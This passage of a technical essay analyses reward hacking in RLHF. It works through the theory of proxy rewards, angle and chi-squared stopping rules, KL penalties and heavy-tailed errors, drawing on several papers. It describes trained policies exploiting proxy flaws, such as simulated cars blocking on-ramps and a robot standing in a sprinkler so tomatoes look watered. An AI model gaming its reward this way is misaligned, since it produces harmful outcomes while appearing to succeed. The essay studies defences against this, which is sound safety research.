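With $q=0.0001$ it is 0.9982, the cosine of 3.4°. But the projected angle weights every action equally. Subtracting the averages (0.49 for the true reward and 0.52 for the proxy) leaves vectors with squared lengths of 26.99 and 26.96 and a dot product of 22.52. The cosine is about 0.835, so the correct angle is 33.4°.

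Training starts from equal probabilities, with a true reward of 0.49. Steepest ascent first eliminates the useless actions, after which the system picks a good action 96.2% of the time and the harmful one 3.8%, for a true reward of 0.92. The only way to raise the proxy further is to replace good actions with the harmful one, at a gain rate of 0.99.

The projected proxy has length 5.19, so the correct angle gives a threshold of $5.19\sin33.4^\circ$, or 2.86. The gain rate is below this threshold, so training stops at 0.92. The estimated angle gives a threshold of only 0.31, so training continues until the system always picks the harmful action and the true reward is −1, the lowest possible.

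Any bound above 11.0°, even an inaccurate one, would have prevented this by stopping training at 0.92, because $5.19\sin11.0^\circ$ equals the gain rate of 0.99. Developers can calculate this critical angle from the proxy alone, then consider whether they are confident that the angle between the two rewards is smaller. In this example, the data would have given them false confidence. For the estimate to reach 11.0°, the harmful action would have had to appear about once in 970 samples, ten times as often as it did.

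More expert time would not necessarily help. Even with 10,000 judgements, there is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't include the harmful action, in which case the estimated angle is zero. Experts who judged each action once would find the correct angle with only 100 judgements. But nobody can judge every possible reply of a language model, and replies picked uniformly at random would almost all be gibberish.

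### Low error and large regret

A reward model can have a low average error on its data and still lead training to a policy with large regret, as in the hundred-action example. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem error-regret mismatch.

Their definition concerns the data distribution $D$, which gives the probability of each state and action in the data. Let $\epsilon$ be the permitted average error and $L$ the permitted regret, measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. The distribution is safe if every reward model $R_1$ with

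$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|R_1(s,a)-R_0(s,a)|}{\operatorname{range}R_0}\right]\le\epsilon$$

leads to regret below $L$ when a policy fully optimises it. A single reward model that breaks this condition makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely the learning algorithm is to produce that model.

The paper's positive result, Theorem 3.1, applies when the data give some probability to every action in every state. For any $L$ above zero, there is then an error small enough to make the distribution safe. As the average error shrinks towards zero, the reward model has to become accurate everywhere, and eventually its best policy is also good by the true reward. According to Fluri's own summary of the paper (2025), Proposition 3.2 guarantees safety if

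$$\epsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{range}J_{R_0}}{\operatorname{range}R_0}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L.$$

The difficulty is the minimum, the probability of the rarest action in the data. If a system repeatedly chooses among the hundred actions, $(1-\gamma)$ and the ratio of ranges cancel out, and the minimum is 0.0001. To guarantee regret below 10%, the average error must be below 0.000007. The proxy in the example is wrong by 3, on a range of 2, once in 10,000 samples, so its average error is 0.00015. An error that small would look excellent in any ordinary test, but it is about 21 times too large for the guarantee.

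Fluri and colleagues show that the limit is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the best possible. The example shows why it can't be much looser. Suppose the proxy gave the harmful action a score of 1, level with the good actions. Its average error would be only 0.0001, but a policy that always chose the harmful action would still be among the best by the proxy. For $L=1$, the formula allows an error of 0.000071, which is smaller by a factor of exactly $\sqrt2$. Even with data spread perfectly evenly over the 2.5 billion two-token replies, keeping regret under 10% would require an average error below $3\times10^{-11}$.

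Proposition 3.3 instead fixes the error and describes data distributions that are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and everything that policy does makes up less than $\epsilon$ of the data. To see why, take the true reward and change it only for the things this policy does, giving each the highest true reward available anywhere. The average error is below $\epsilon$ because the changes affect so little of the data, but the bad policy is optimal under the changed reward.

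Fluri's summary gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data may contain many harmful answers with low scores. But a harmful answer can be written in so many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, that some will be very rare in the data. A reward model could overrate a rare style with almost no effect on its measured error, and training could then lead the chatbot to use it.

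If there are enough bad policies, no data distribution is safe. Corollary 3.4 requires at least $1/\epsilon$ policies with regret of at least $L$, no two of which ever take the same action in the same state. Their shares of the data can't add up to more than 1, so at least one of them has a share of $\epsilon$ or less. In the hundred-action example, the 49 useless actions and the harmful one provide 50 such policies for $L=0.5$. If the permitted error $\epsilon$ is 2%, no way of collecting data is safe, even sampling all the actions equally.

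Theorem 3.5 also provides an exact test, since a distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Fluri and colleagues give an algorithm for calculating them. For the data in the example and $L=1$, the key inequality requires the harmful action's share to exceed $\epsilon$, but we could write it down only because we knew which action was harmful. The inequalities depend on the true reward and on which policies have high regret, and developers who already knew these would not need the test.

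These are all worst-case results. According to Fluri's summary, deep learning often does better than its worst case, and nobody yet knows how much of the error seen in real RLHF systems comes from this mismatch. The theorems show that a low average error can't by itself justify a bound on regret, but they leave open whether a typical reward model with low error will fail.

### Does a penalty for drifting help?

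A trained policy can still choose the harmful action most of the time when training penalises movement away from a reference policy, as most RLHF training does. Suppose that the reference policy chooses actions as often as they appear in the data, and that training maximises the proxy minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. With $\lambda=0.2$, the trained policy chooses the harmful action 2.9% of the time and the true reward is 0.94. With $\lambda=0.1$, these figures are 81.5% and −0.63.

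The stronger penalty works only because the proxy's mistake is fairly small. If the proxy scored the harmful action 4 instead of 2, the policy trained with $\lambda=0.2$ would choose it 99.8% of the time. The average error would rise only from 0.00015 to 0.00025, which an error test would hardly detect.

Fluri and colleagues prove general versions of both halves of this example. Theorem 4.1 applies to penalties that are smallest at the reference policy. If the data cover everything and training on the true reward would also have moved the policy away from the reference, a low enough error ensures that the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy. But Theorem 4.2 shows that a data distribution is still unsafe if the worst policy's actions make up less than $\epsilon/(1+C)$ of the data, where $C$ depends partly on the strength of the penalty. With a stronger penalty, it can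 take a bigger mistake in the reward model to produce a bad policy, but a bigger mistake need not raise the average error if it affects rarer actions.

Theorem 6.1 applies this to RLHF with a KL penalty, where the reward model learns from pairs of answers sampled from the reference policy. The data are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference policy gives with low enough probability. Fluri argues in a summary that language models usually meet this condition, because they put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers. A good reference policy rarely gives terrible answers, so the reward model is trained on few examples of them.

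### Inferring the angle from the learning method

The other suggestion was to infer the angle from how developers trained the proxy. Standard learning theory relates a model's error to the amount of training data, but it assumes that the model will face the same kind of data later. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) first derives an error bound under that assumption, then extends it to a method that uses importance weighting, which gives more weight to examples that the current policy produces more often than the policy that supplied the data.

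Reweighting works best when the data already contain enough examples of the new behaviour. At the bend in the hundred-action example, the policy chooses the harmful action 3.8% of the time, compared with 0.01% in the data, so each harmful example would need a weight of about 385. A sample of 10,000 would contain about one harmful example, and a single mistaken judgement could reverse the correction. If the sample contained none, reweighting could not account for the harmful action.

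More data also can't fix a reward model that is unable to represent the true reward. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, for every learning method there is some true reward that causes regret with two parts. One part shrinks as the sample grows, but the other remains however large the sample is, because it depends on how closely the available reward functions can approximate the true reward. To infer a bound on the angle, developers would need to know the size of this approximation error, which again requires comparing the reward model with the true reward.

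Methods that infer a reward from people's behaviour add another assumption, because they need a model of how preferences lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), who study these methods in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that the real relationship is much more complex than the usual models.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) bounds the largest error in the inferred reward, which is closer to what a stopping rule needs than a bound on the average error. The bound depends on how often the observed agent visited each state. It assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. The paper notes that a person could behave exactly this way only by knowing the value of every action perfectly. If people differ from the model, the calculated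 bound may be too low, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

### Approximation or generalisation?

These results make John Wentworth's objection to the angle rule more precise. He wrote that Goodhart's law "is about generalization, not approximation". If a proxy is within some small amount of the true reward everywhere, optimising it loses at most twice that amount of true reward, so approximation errors alone do little harm. The serious harm occurs in cases like the snake bounty, or the Soviet factories that earned rewards for the number of nails they made and so produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

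As its defender concedes, the equal weighting of states and actions is far from any distribution people would see in practice, and many of the numbers the method needs are hard to approximate. The defence works for the theorem, since 33.4° is the correct angle in the hundred-action example and the rule stops in time when it has that angle. But Wentworth's objection still applies to estimating the angle. Data from current behaviour can show how well the proxy approximates the true reward for that behaviour, while the correct bound depends on how well the proxy generalises.

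Another commenter had the opposite worry about the equal weighting, that two rewards might seem close because they agree on many improbable states while differing on the few that matter. This can happen, but a correct bound allows for it. Suppose there are 10,000 actions, of which 5,000 are good, 4,999 are useless and one is harmful, with the same rewards as before. The projected angle is now only 3.4°, although the harmful action is just as bad. But the projected proxy is also longer, at 50.0, so the threshold is 3.0. Once the useless actions have gone, the gain rate is 1.0, which is below the threshold, and the rule stops with a true reward above 0.99.

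An angle of 3.4° is therefore safe with 10,000 equally common actions but disastrous with 100 actions when the harmful one is rare. The calculation with 100 actions failed because it combined an angle weighted by the data with unweighted lengths and distances. For a single choice, the proof of Theorem 1 also works if the angle, lengths and distances all use the same weights. The distance between two policies is then the square root of the sum, over all actions, of the squared change in probability divided by the action's share of the data. A move towards a rare action counts as long, so its gain rate is low. With 100 actions and the estimated angle of 3.4°, the weighted threshold is 0.030. The gain rate is 0.173 while training eliminates the useless actions and falls to 0.010 once it starts to favour the harmful one, so the weighted rule stops at 0.92. Guarantees stated under the reference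 policy rely on a similar weighting.

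## Are there guarantees that rest on quantities measurable before training?

Some guarantees need only a limit on how far training moves from the reference policy and a measure of how well the proxy tracks the true reward on that policy's answers. Developers can get this measure before training by sampling answers from the reference policy and asking people to rate them. The weighted rule that stopped in time in the hundred-action example has a guarantee of this kind.

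### Correlation under the reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* defines an $r$-correlated proxy as a reward whose correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. One of its examples is a traffic simulator in which the true reward is a short total commute and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. But self-driving cars trained on the proxy learn to block the on-ramps, which speeds up the highway and leaves the cars behind them waiting indefinitely.

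Under the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. If true reward starts at 50 with the reference policy, peaks at 80 and ends at 60, the Goodhart drop is 20, but this is not reward hacking because the final reward is still above 50.

The guarantee measures movement by the chi-squared divergence. If $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and $\mu_\pi$ are the occupancy measures of the reference and trained policies, scaled to add up to 1, then

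$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}})^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Suppose training raises the probability of one answer from 1% to 50%. The chi-squared divergence is then 24 and the KL divergence is 1.6. If the answer had started at 0.01% instead, the chi-squared divergence would be 2,499, about a hundred times as large, while the KL divergence would be 3.9, only 2.4 times as large.

To derive the guarantee, subtract from each reward its average under the reference policy and divide by its standard deviation there. Call the results $\tilde Z$ for the proxy and $Z$ for the true reward. The true reward then splits into two parts, $Z=r\tilde Z+E$, where $E$ is uncorrelated with the proxy and has variance $1-r^2$. If training raises the proxy by $g$ standard deviations, the true reward changes by

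$$rg+\sum_{s,a}(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}})\,E.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the dot product of two lists is never larger than the product of their lengths. Dividing the change in behaviour by $\sqrt{\mu_{\text{ref}}}$ and multiplying $E$ by the same factor leaves the sum as it was, but the lengths of the two lists are now $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Therefore

$$\text{true gain}\ge rg-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}.$$

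This can be improved. Movement along the proxy's own direction contributes nothing to the sum, because $E$ is uncorrelated with the proxy. Only the sideways movement can do harm, which gives the tight version:

$$\text{true gain}\ge rg-\sqrt{(1-r^2)(\chi^2-g^2)}.$$

This is the repaired regret argument from the angle rule, with $r$ as the cosine of the angle and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ as the distance. The guaranteed gain is positive exactly when $g/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, the sine of the angle. This condition is the weighted sine rule from the hundred-action example.

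The theorem in *Correlated Proxies* has a slightly different form, $\frac1r\bigl(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}\bigr)$. It reaches zero at the same point as the tight version and is a little lower elsewhere.

As an invented example, suppose the correlation is 0.8, so the sine is 0.6, and developers save three checkpoints during training.

| Checkpoint | Proxy gain | Chi-squared divergence | Gain per unit of distance | Guaranteed true gain | Correlation needed for a positive guarantee |
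|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 9 | 0.50 | −0.36 | 0.87 |

Of these three checkpoints, the first has the best guarantee, so training should stop there. Testing each step separately leads to the same choice. The first two checkpoints are at distances of 1.22 and 2 from the reference policy, so they are at least 0.78 apart. The proxy reward rises by only 0.3 between them, a rate of at most 0.39 per unit of distance, which is below 0.6.

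Developers who aren't sure of the correlation can use the last column, which depends only on the proxy and the divergence. If they are confident that the correlation is above 0.58 but not that it is above 0.76, they can accept the first checkpoint and reject the second.

### How accurate do the measurements have to be?

Developers estimate the correlation from a sample of ratings, and small errors in the estimate can matter a great deal. In the hundred-action example, the correct correlation is 0.9982. A policy that always picks the harmful action raises the proxy by 3.0 standard deviations at a distance of 100. The tight version then allows for a fall of 3.0 in the true reward, which matches the actual fall. If the developers' estimate were 0.9996, the sine would drop from 0.060 to 0.028, and this policy would pass the test. As with the angle, developers therefore need a cautious limit that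 allows for actions the sample may have missed.

Correlation can also understate how good a proxy is because, unlike the projected angle, it is affected by potential shaping. If developers add shaping to a perfect proxy, and the shaping has the same variance as the proxy and is uncorrelated with it, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.71, even though the proxy still ranks policies perfectly. The guarantee remains valid, but training stops sooner than necessary.

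The divergence is harder to measure than the correlation, and developers can measure it only once training has produced a new policy. *Correlated Proxies* trains a second neural network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. A perfectly trained discriminator gives the logarithm of the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ for each state and action. Exponentiating this recovers the ratio, and averaging the ratio over the new policy's behaviour and subtracting 1 gives the chi-squared divergence. The exponentiation can turn small errors in the discriminator's output into large errors in the estimate.

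A language model gives the probability of any single reply directly, so no discriminator is necessary, but the average over sampled replies is still unreliable. Suppose the trained model gives a certain answer once in 1,000 replies and the reference model gives it once in 10 million. This answer adds 10 to the divergence, but a sample of 500 replies misses it 61% of the time. If the sample at checkpoint 1 missed such an answer, the real divergence would be 11.5 instead of 1.5, and the guaranteed gain would be −1.14 instead of 0.38.

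The guarantee may be useless for a heavily trained model even if the measurement is perfect. The chi-squared divergence is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}-1$, so at a KL divergence of 5 it is at least 147. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy must then have risen by more than 7.3 standard deviations for the guarantee to exceed zero.

For best-of-n sampling, the divergence doesn't need to be estimated, because it is exactly $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$ if no two answers have the same score. Suppose proxy scores follow a normal distribution and the correlation is again 0.8. The guaranteed gain is then 0.38 for two samples, 0.54 for five, 0.41 for ten, 0.05 for twenty and −1.93 for a hundred, so the cautious choice is five. If the proxy's errors were ordinary noise, the true gain from a hundred samples would be about 2.0, so stopping at five could mean giving up much of the possible gain.

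*Correlated Proxies* also proves that in some environments no policy has a guarantee above zero, even though some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward. In other environments, maximising the guarantee gives the best policy under the true reward, however low the correlation. Developers can find out which kind of environment they have only by trying to raise the guarantee.

### Penalising the divergence in practice

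The experiments in *Correlated Proxies*, first published in 2024, used a penalty instead of a stopping rule. Training maximised the proxy minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and the theorem suggests setting $\lambda$ to the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Besides traffic, the environments included a simulated pandemic, where the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, and simulated diabetes patients, where the proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin. An RLHF task used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes but could also stand in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered.

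The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
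| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every environment showed reward hacking. The chi-squared penalty improved on the reference policy in all five, while the KL penalty on actions barely changed the pandemic results and slightly worsened the glucose results. In RLHF, the gap between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. These figures are for the best value of $\lambda$, which the experimenters found by comparing true rewards. They show that a good value exists, but not that developers could have chosen it from a measured correlation.

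The KL penalty on actions does badly in some environments because small changes to each action can add up. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance at each step of permanently leaving a safe area, and training raises this to 1%. The KL divergence at each step is only 0.014, but after 200 steps the agent has left the safe area 87% of the time, compared with 18% before training. *Correlated Proxies* proves that no penalty of this type, based only on the difference between action probabilities in each state, can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

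For a chatbot that writes one reply to one prompt, penalising actions and penalising occupancy measures are equivalent. According to the paper, the two would probably diverge once developers trained language models over multi-turn conversations or with tools, where the model's actions affect its later inputs.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), a successor to *Correlated Proxies*, uses max-min optimisation, which trains the policy to do as well as possible in the worst case. Its penalty needs the square of the average proxy reward, like the $g^2$ in the tight version. Squaring a sample average overestimates this quantity on average, because random errors become positive when squared. The method avoids this bias by drawing a second, independent batch of behaviour from the same policy.

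### Average error and coverage

A reward model's average error on the reference policy's answers can also support a guarantee. *Correlated Proxies* shows that if the mean squared error is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is at least $1-\epsilon$. The same algebra gives a slightly stronger lower bound, $\sqrt{1-\epsilon}$, so an error of 20% of the variance ensures a correlation of at least 0.89.

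Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work with the squared error directly and bound the regret of methods that select among sampled answers. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error on one prompt, with answers drawn from the reference policy. The other quantity they need is coverage, which compares the reference policy with some better policy $\pi^\star$:

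$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^\star}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

This coverage coefficient equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of $\pi^\star$ from the reference policy, so a lower value means better coverage. If the reference policy answers a maths question correctly 5% of the time, and $\pi^\star$ gives the same correct answers in the same proportions but no wrong ones, the coefficient is $1/0.05 = 20$.

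Cauchy–Schwarz again limits the proxy's error in a policy's average reward to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ is that policy's coverage number. In the hundred-action example, the proxy is wrong by 3 once in 10,000 samples, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.03. A policy that always picks the harmful action has a coverage number of 10,000, so the bound is $0.03\times100=3$, which equals the actual error.

Regret can arise because the proxy underrates the good policy or overrates the selected one. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method and any coverage number $C$ of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, some pair of true reward and reward model causes regret of at least $\frac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. With $C=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this lower bound is about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1.

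For best-of-n, no answer can become more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the proxy overrates the result by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. This grows with $n$. On the other hand, a small sample may not contain a good answer. If we leave out constants and logarithms, the limit on regret is

$$\frac{C}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt n.$$

With the same numbers, this is 0.47 for 50 samples, 0.24 for about 250 and 0.46 for 2,000. Because the constants are missing, only the shape of this curve is informative. The best $n$ is proportional to $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, so if the error is eight times what developers believe, they will draw four times as many samples as they should. Huang and colleagues show that drawing too many can increase regret, which in some cases grows roughly as fast as $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ for large $n$.

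Best-of-n does better if $\pi^\star$ never makes any answer much more likely than the reference policy does. In the maths example, $\pi^\star$ makes every correct answer 20 times as likely. Sixty samples will then all be wrong only 4.6% of the time, so there is no need to draw hundreds. With a well-chosen $n$, regret is close to the lowest any method can achieve.

Developers can measure the error before training if people can rate a sample of answers accurately. The coverage is often assumed, because it depends on a good policy that nobody has found yet. When answers are either right or wrong, developers can estimate the coverage from how often the reference policy is right. Both quantities vary between prompts. For example, a mean squared error of 0.0001 over all prompts might come from a mean squared error of 0.01 on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest. On that one prompt in a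 hundred, $\varepsilon$ would be ten times as large as the average suggests.

### Selection without a limit on samples

Huang and colleagues also propose a method that needs no limit on $n$, which they call InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the policy that maximises the proxy minus $\beta$ times half the chi-squared divergence. That policy multiplies the reference probability of an answer with proxy score $\hat r$ by

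$$\max\left\{\frac{\hat r-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right\}.$$

Answers that score below the cut-off $\lambda$ are ruled out. Above it, the multiplier rises linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. The method first uses a sample of answers to find the $\lambda$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It then considers sampled answers one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier.

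In the hundred-action example, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 led to the harmful action 81.5% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, this method chooses it 0.12% of the time and gets a true reward of 0.998. The two weights are not directly comparable, but even with $\beta=0.01$ the method chooses the harmful action only 1.0% of the time. It chooses that action every time only if $\beta$ is 0.0001 or lower.

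For a fixed $\beta$, drawing more samples brings the method closer to this policy and then has no further effect, so the regret bound holds for every sufficiently large $n$. With the best $\beta$, regret is at most a constant times $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, which matches the limit for any method. Reducing the reward model's error eightfold reduces this bound eightfold, but reduces the general bound for best-of-n only about fourfold. Developers no longer have to choose when to stop sampling, but they do have to choose $\beta$, which sets how much to distrust the proxy. The best $\beta$ is proportional to $\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, so they still need to know the error and the coverage.

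Huang and colleagues tested the new method on school maths problems, harder competition problems, and multiple-choice questions in maths and chemistry. With the small model Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on school maths by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the new method gained 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. They also used the best $\beta$ for the new method but did not tune $n$ for best-of-n, which probably exaggerated the new method's advantage.

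### When a KL budget gives no protection

Developers usually limit KL divergence instead of chi-squared divergence, partly because KL is much easier to estimate. The answer that added 10 to the chi-squared divergence in the earlier example adds only 0.009 to the KL divergence, so a sample that misses it still gives nearly the same KL estimate. But because rare answers affect KL so little, limiting it is also a weak safeguard.

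*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a proxy that equals the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In that case, there are policies with an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

For example, suppose that under the reference policy, the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ for every $t > 1$. A new policy usually behaves like the reference policy, but with probability $10/t$ it gives an answer with error above $t$.

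| Error threshold $t$ | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |

In every row, the average error rises by about 15, because rarer answers have proportionally larger errors. The KL divergence still shrinks towards zero, because the amount added by making an answer more likely grows only with the logarithm of how rare it was. If the error followed a normal distribution instead, limiting the KL divergence to 0.02 would limit the rise in the average error to 0.2 standard deviations.

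If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy has almost the same true reward as it does. The proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while the true reward barely improves. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the true reward does not collapse.

A chi-squared budget would prevent the failure in the table. The error has a standard deviation of 0.87, so by Cauchy–Schwarz a budget of 4 limits the rise in its average to 1.7. But this only works if the error has finite variance. If the error exceeded $t$ with probability $1/t^{1.5}$, its variance would be infinite, and the chi-squared divergence of the new policy would also shrink towards zero. The correlation and the mean squared error would then have no finite true values. Estimates of both from any sample of ratings would still look ordinary, so the problem might go unnoticed.

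If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. This can fail when the error depends on the true reward. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers, but it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of average. A proxy score above 6 is then about a million times more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large positive error than from an excellent one, so selecting for very high scores produces mediocre answers.

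In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 sequences written by a seven-billion-parameter Llama chat model looked approximately normal. They also searched for inputs that one reward model greatly overrated. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would add about 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so the input would not help a policy get high reward within a KL budget. The tests measured the tail of the reward, and it is reasonable but not certain to infer from it that the error is light-tailed. They also covered only a tiny share of more than $10^{2000}$ possible inputs.

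Light tails don't explain why true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors there depended on quality, because answers that the reward model greatly overrated also tended to have features people dislike. Developers can rule out heavy tails by using a bounded reward, such as a rubric score between 0 and 1, but this doesn't make the errors independent of quality. It can also introduce a new error where extreme outcomes matter. For example, a capped reward can give a trading system the same penalty for a ruinous loss as for a large one.

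## What can a few checks against the true reward settle?

Developers who can pay people to judge a model a few times during training don't have to assume a bound on the angle or correlation between the proxy and true rewards, because these checks measure the true reward directly, though with some error. A few checks can show that the true reward has passed its peak, and developers can sometimes use them to predict a peak that is still ahead. The prediction becomes unreliable when the peak is far from anything people have rated.

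Human ratings are also an imperfect measure of the true reward. Gao and colleagues point out that people sometimes choose answers that only appear to match what they want. The methods below assume that the ratings are correct on average.

### Stopping when the ratings fall

The simplest method is to save a copy of the model at intervals, have people rate each copy, and stop when the ratings decline. Moskovitz and colleagues call this simple but expensive. Much of the expense comes from collecting enough ratings to tell a real decline from noise.

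Suppose at each check, people compare 400 of the trained model's answers with the reference model's, and prefer the trained model's about 60% of the time. The standard error of each win rate is about 2.4 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two checks is about 3.5 points. If the true win rate is rising by 2 points between checks, the measured rate will still fall 28% of the time. Stopping at the first fall would end many runs that were still improving.

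Waiting for two falls in a row reduces the chance of a false alarm at any given pair of checks to about 3%, but it also delays the response to a real decline. If the true win rate is falling by 2 points between checks, the first two checks after the peak will both show a fall only 46% of the time. To act on a single fall with a false alarm rate of 5%, developers would need about 3,200 comparisons per check. Checking more often doesn't remove the problem, because the true reward then changes less from one check to the next.

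*EvalStop* tests the rule of two consecutive falls on a computing system with many simulated training jobs. Each job's evaluation curve came from a formula with added noise. In about 60% of the simulated RLHF jobs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the others it kept rising. The paper compares the rule, which received a score after every 15% of a job, with two rules that ignored the score.

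| When the rule stops a job | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two falls in the evaluation score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| When the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Halfway through every RLHF job | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

Precision is the share of stopped jobs that were over-optimising, and recall is the share of over-optimising jobs that the rule stopped. The false alarm rate is the share of healthy jobs, meaning those not over-optimising, that the rule stopped. Healthy jobs include kinds of fine-tuning that never over-optimise in the simulation, so the rate for healthy RLHF jobs alone is higher, at a little over 2% for the evaluation rule.

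The loss rule's precision is almost the same as that of stopping every RLHF job, so it did no better than picking RLHF jobs at random. The simulator made this almost inevitable, because the loss levelled off at the same stage whether or not an RLHF job over-optimised. The simulator also gave a falling evaluation curve only to the over-optimising jobs, so the evaluation rule only had to detect the fall despite the noise. The experiment therefore shows how noise and delay affect the evaluation rule, but not how often real evaluation scores reveal over-optimisation.

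With the noisiest scores (standard deviation 0.12), precision dropped to 81.1% and recall to 69.6%. Checking after every 5% of a job saved 24% of the planned computation, while checking after every 30% saved less than 1%, because two falls rarely appeared before the job was nearly over. *EvalStop* lists tests on records of real training runs as the main validation still missing.

### Improving the proxy when the rule would stop

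Stopping when checks show a decline in the true reward leaves developers with the same faulty proxy. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using the checks to improve the proxy instead, so that training can continue. Their loop combines the angle rule with an oracle, an idealised source of information about the true reward. It follows the earlier procedure for steepest ascent until a step fails the rule's test. The oracle then supplies a new proxy and a new bound on the angle, and the loop continues. It stops only when no direction raises the current proxy.

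Each bound the oracle returns must exceed the remaining angle, and the bounds must shrink towards zero with repeated calls. According to Proposition 6, the loop then ends at the best policy for the true reward after finitely many calls. The argument relies on a polytope having a finite number of faces. Once the proxy is close enough to the true reward, following the proxy along any face also raises the true reward, so no further step needs the oracle. The proposition gives no figure for the number of calls.

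The proof has a gap, because the loop stops when the policy is best for the current proxy, which may still differ from the true reward. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's prompts are ordinary questions and 30% are urgent, with two possible replies to each kind. On ordinary questions, people and the proxy both score the better reply 1 and the other 0. On urgent questions, the proxy scores the long reply 0.5 and the short reply 0, but people score them the other way round. The angle between the two rewards is 53.1°, and the oracle has correctly bounded it at 60°.

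| Point on the path | Better reply to ordinary questions | Long reply to urgent questions | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0.425 |
| First bend | 93% | 100% | 0.65 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 0.70 |

Both legs pass the test, since the second is safe for any bound up to 63.4°. True reward never falls, as Theorem 1 guarantees. No direction now raises the proxy, so the loop stops at 0.70 without calling the oracle again. The best policy, which gives short replies to urgent questions, earns 0.85.

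Developers could repair the loop by applying the test in reverse before they stop. They would keep calling the oracle until every possible move away from the final policy lowers every reward within the bound. With this proxy, the bound would have to be 26.6° or less. The true angle is larger, so the oracle would first have to supply a better proxy, which would correct the preference for long replies.

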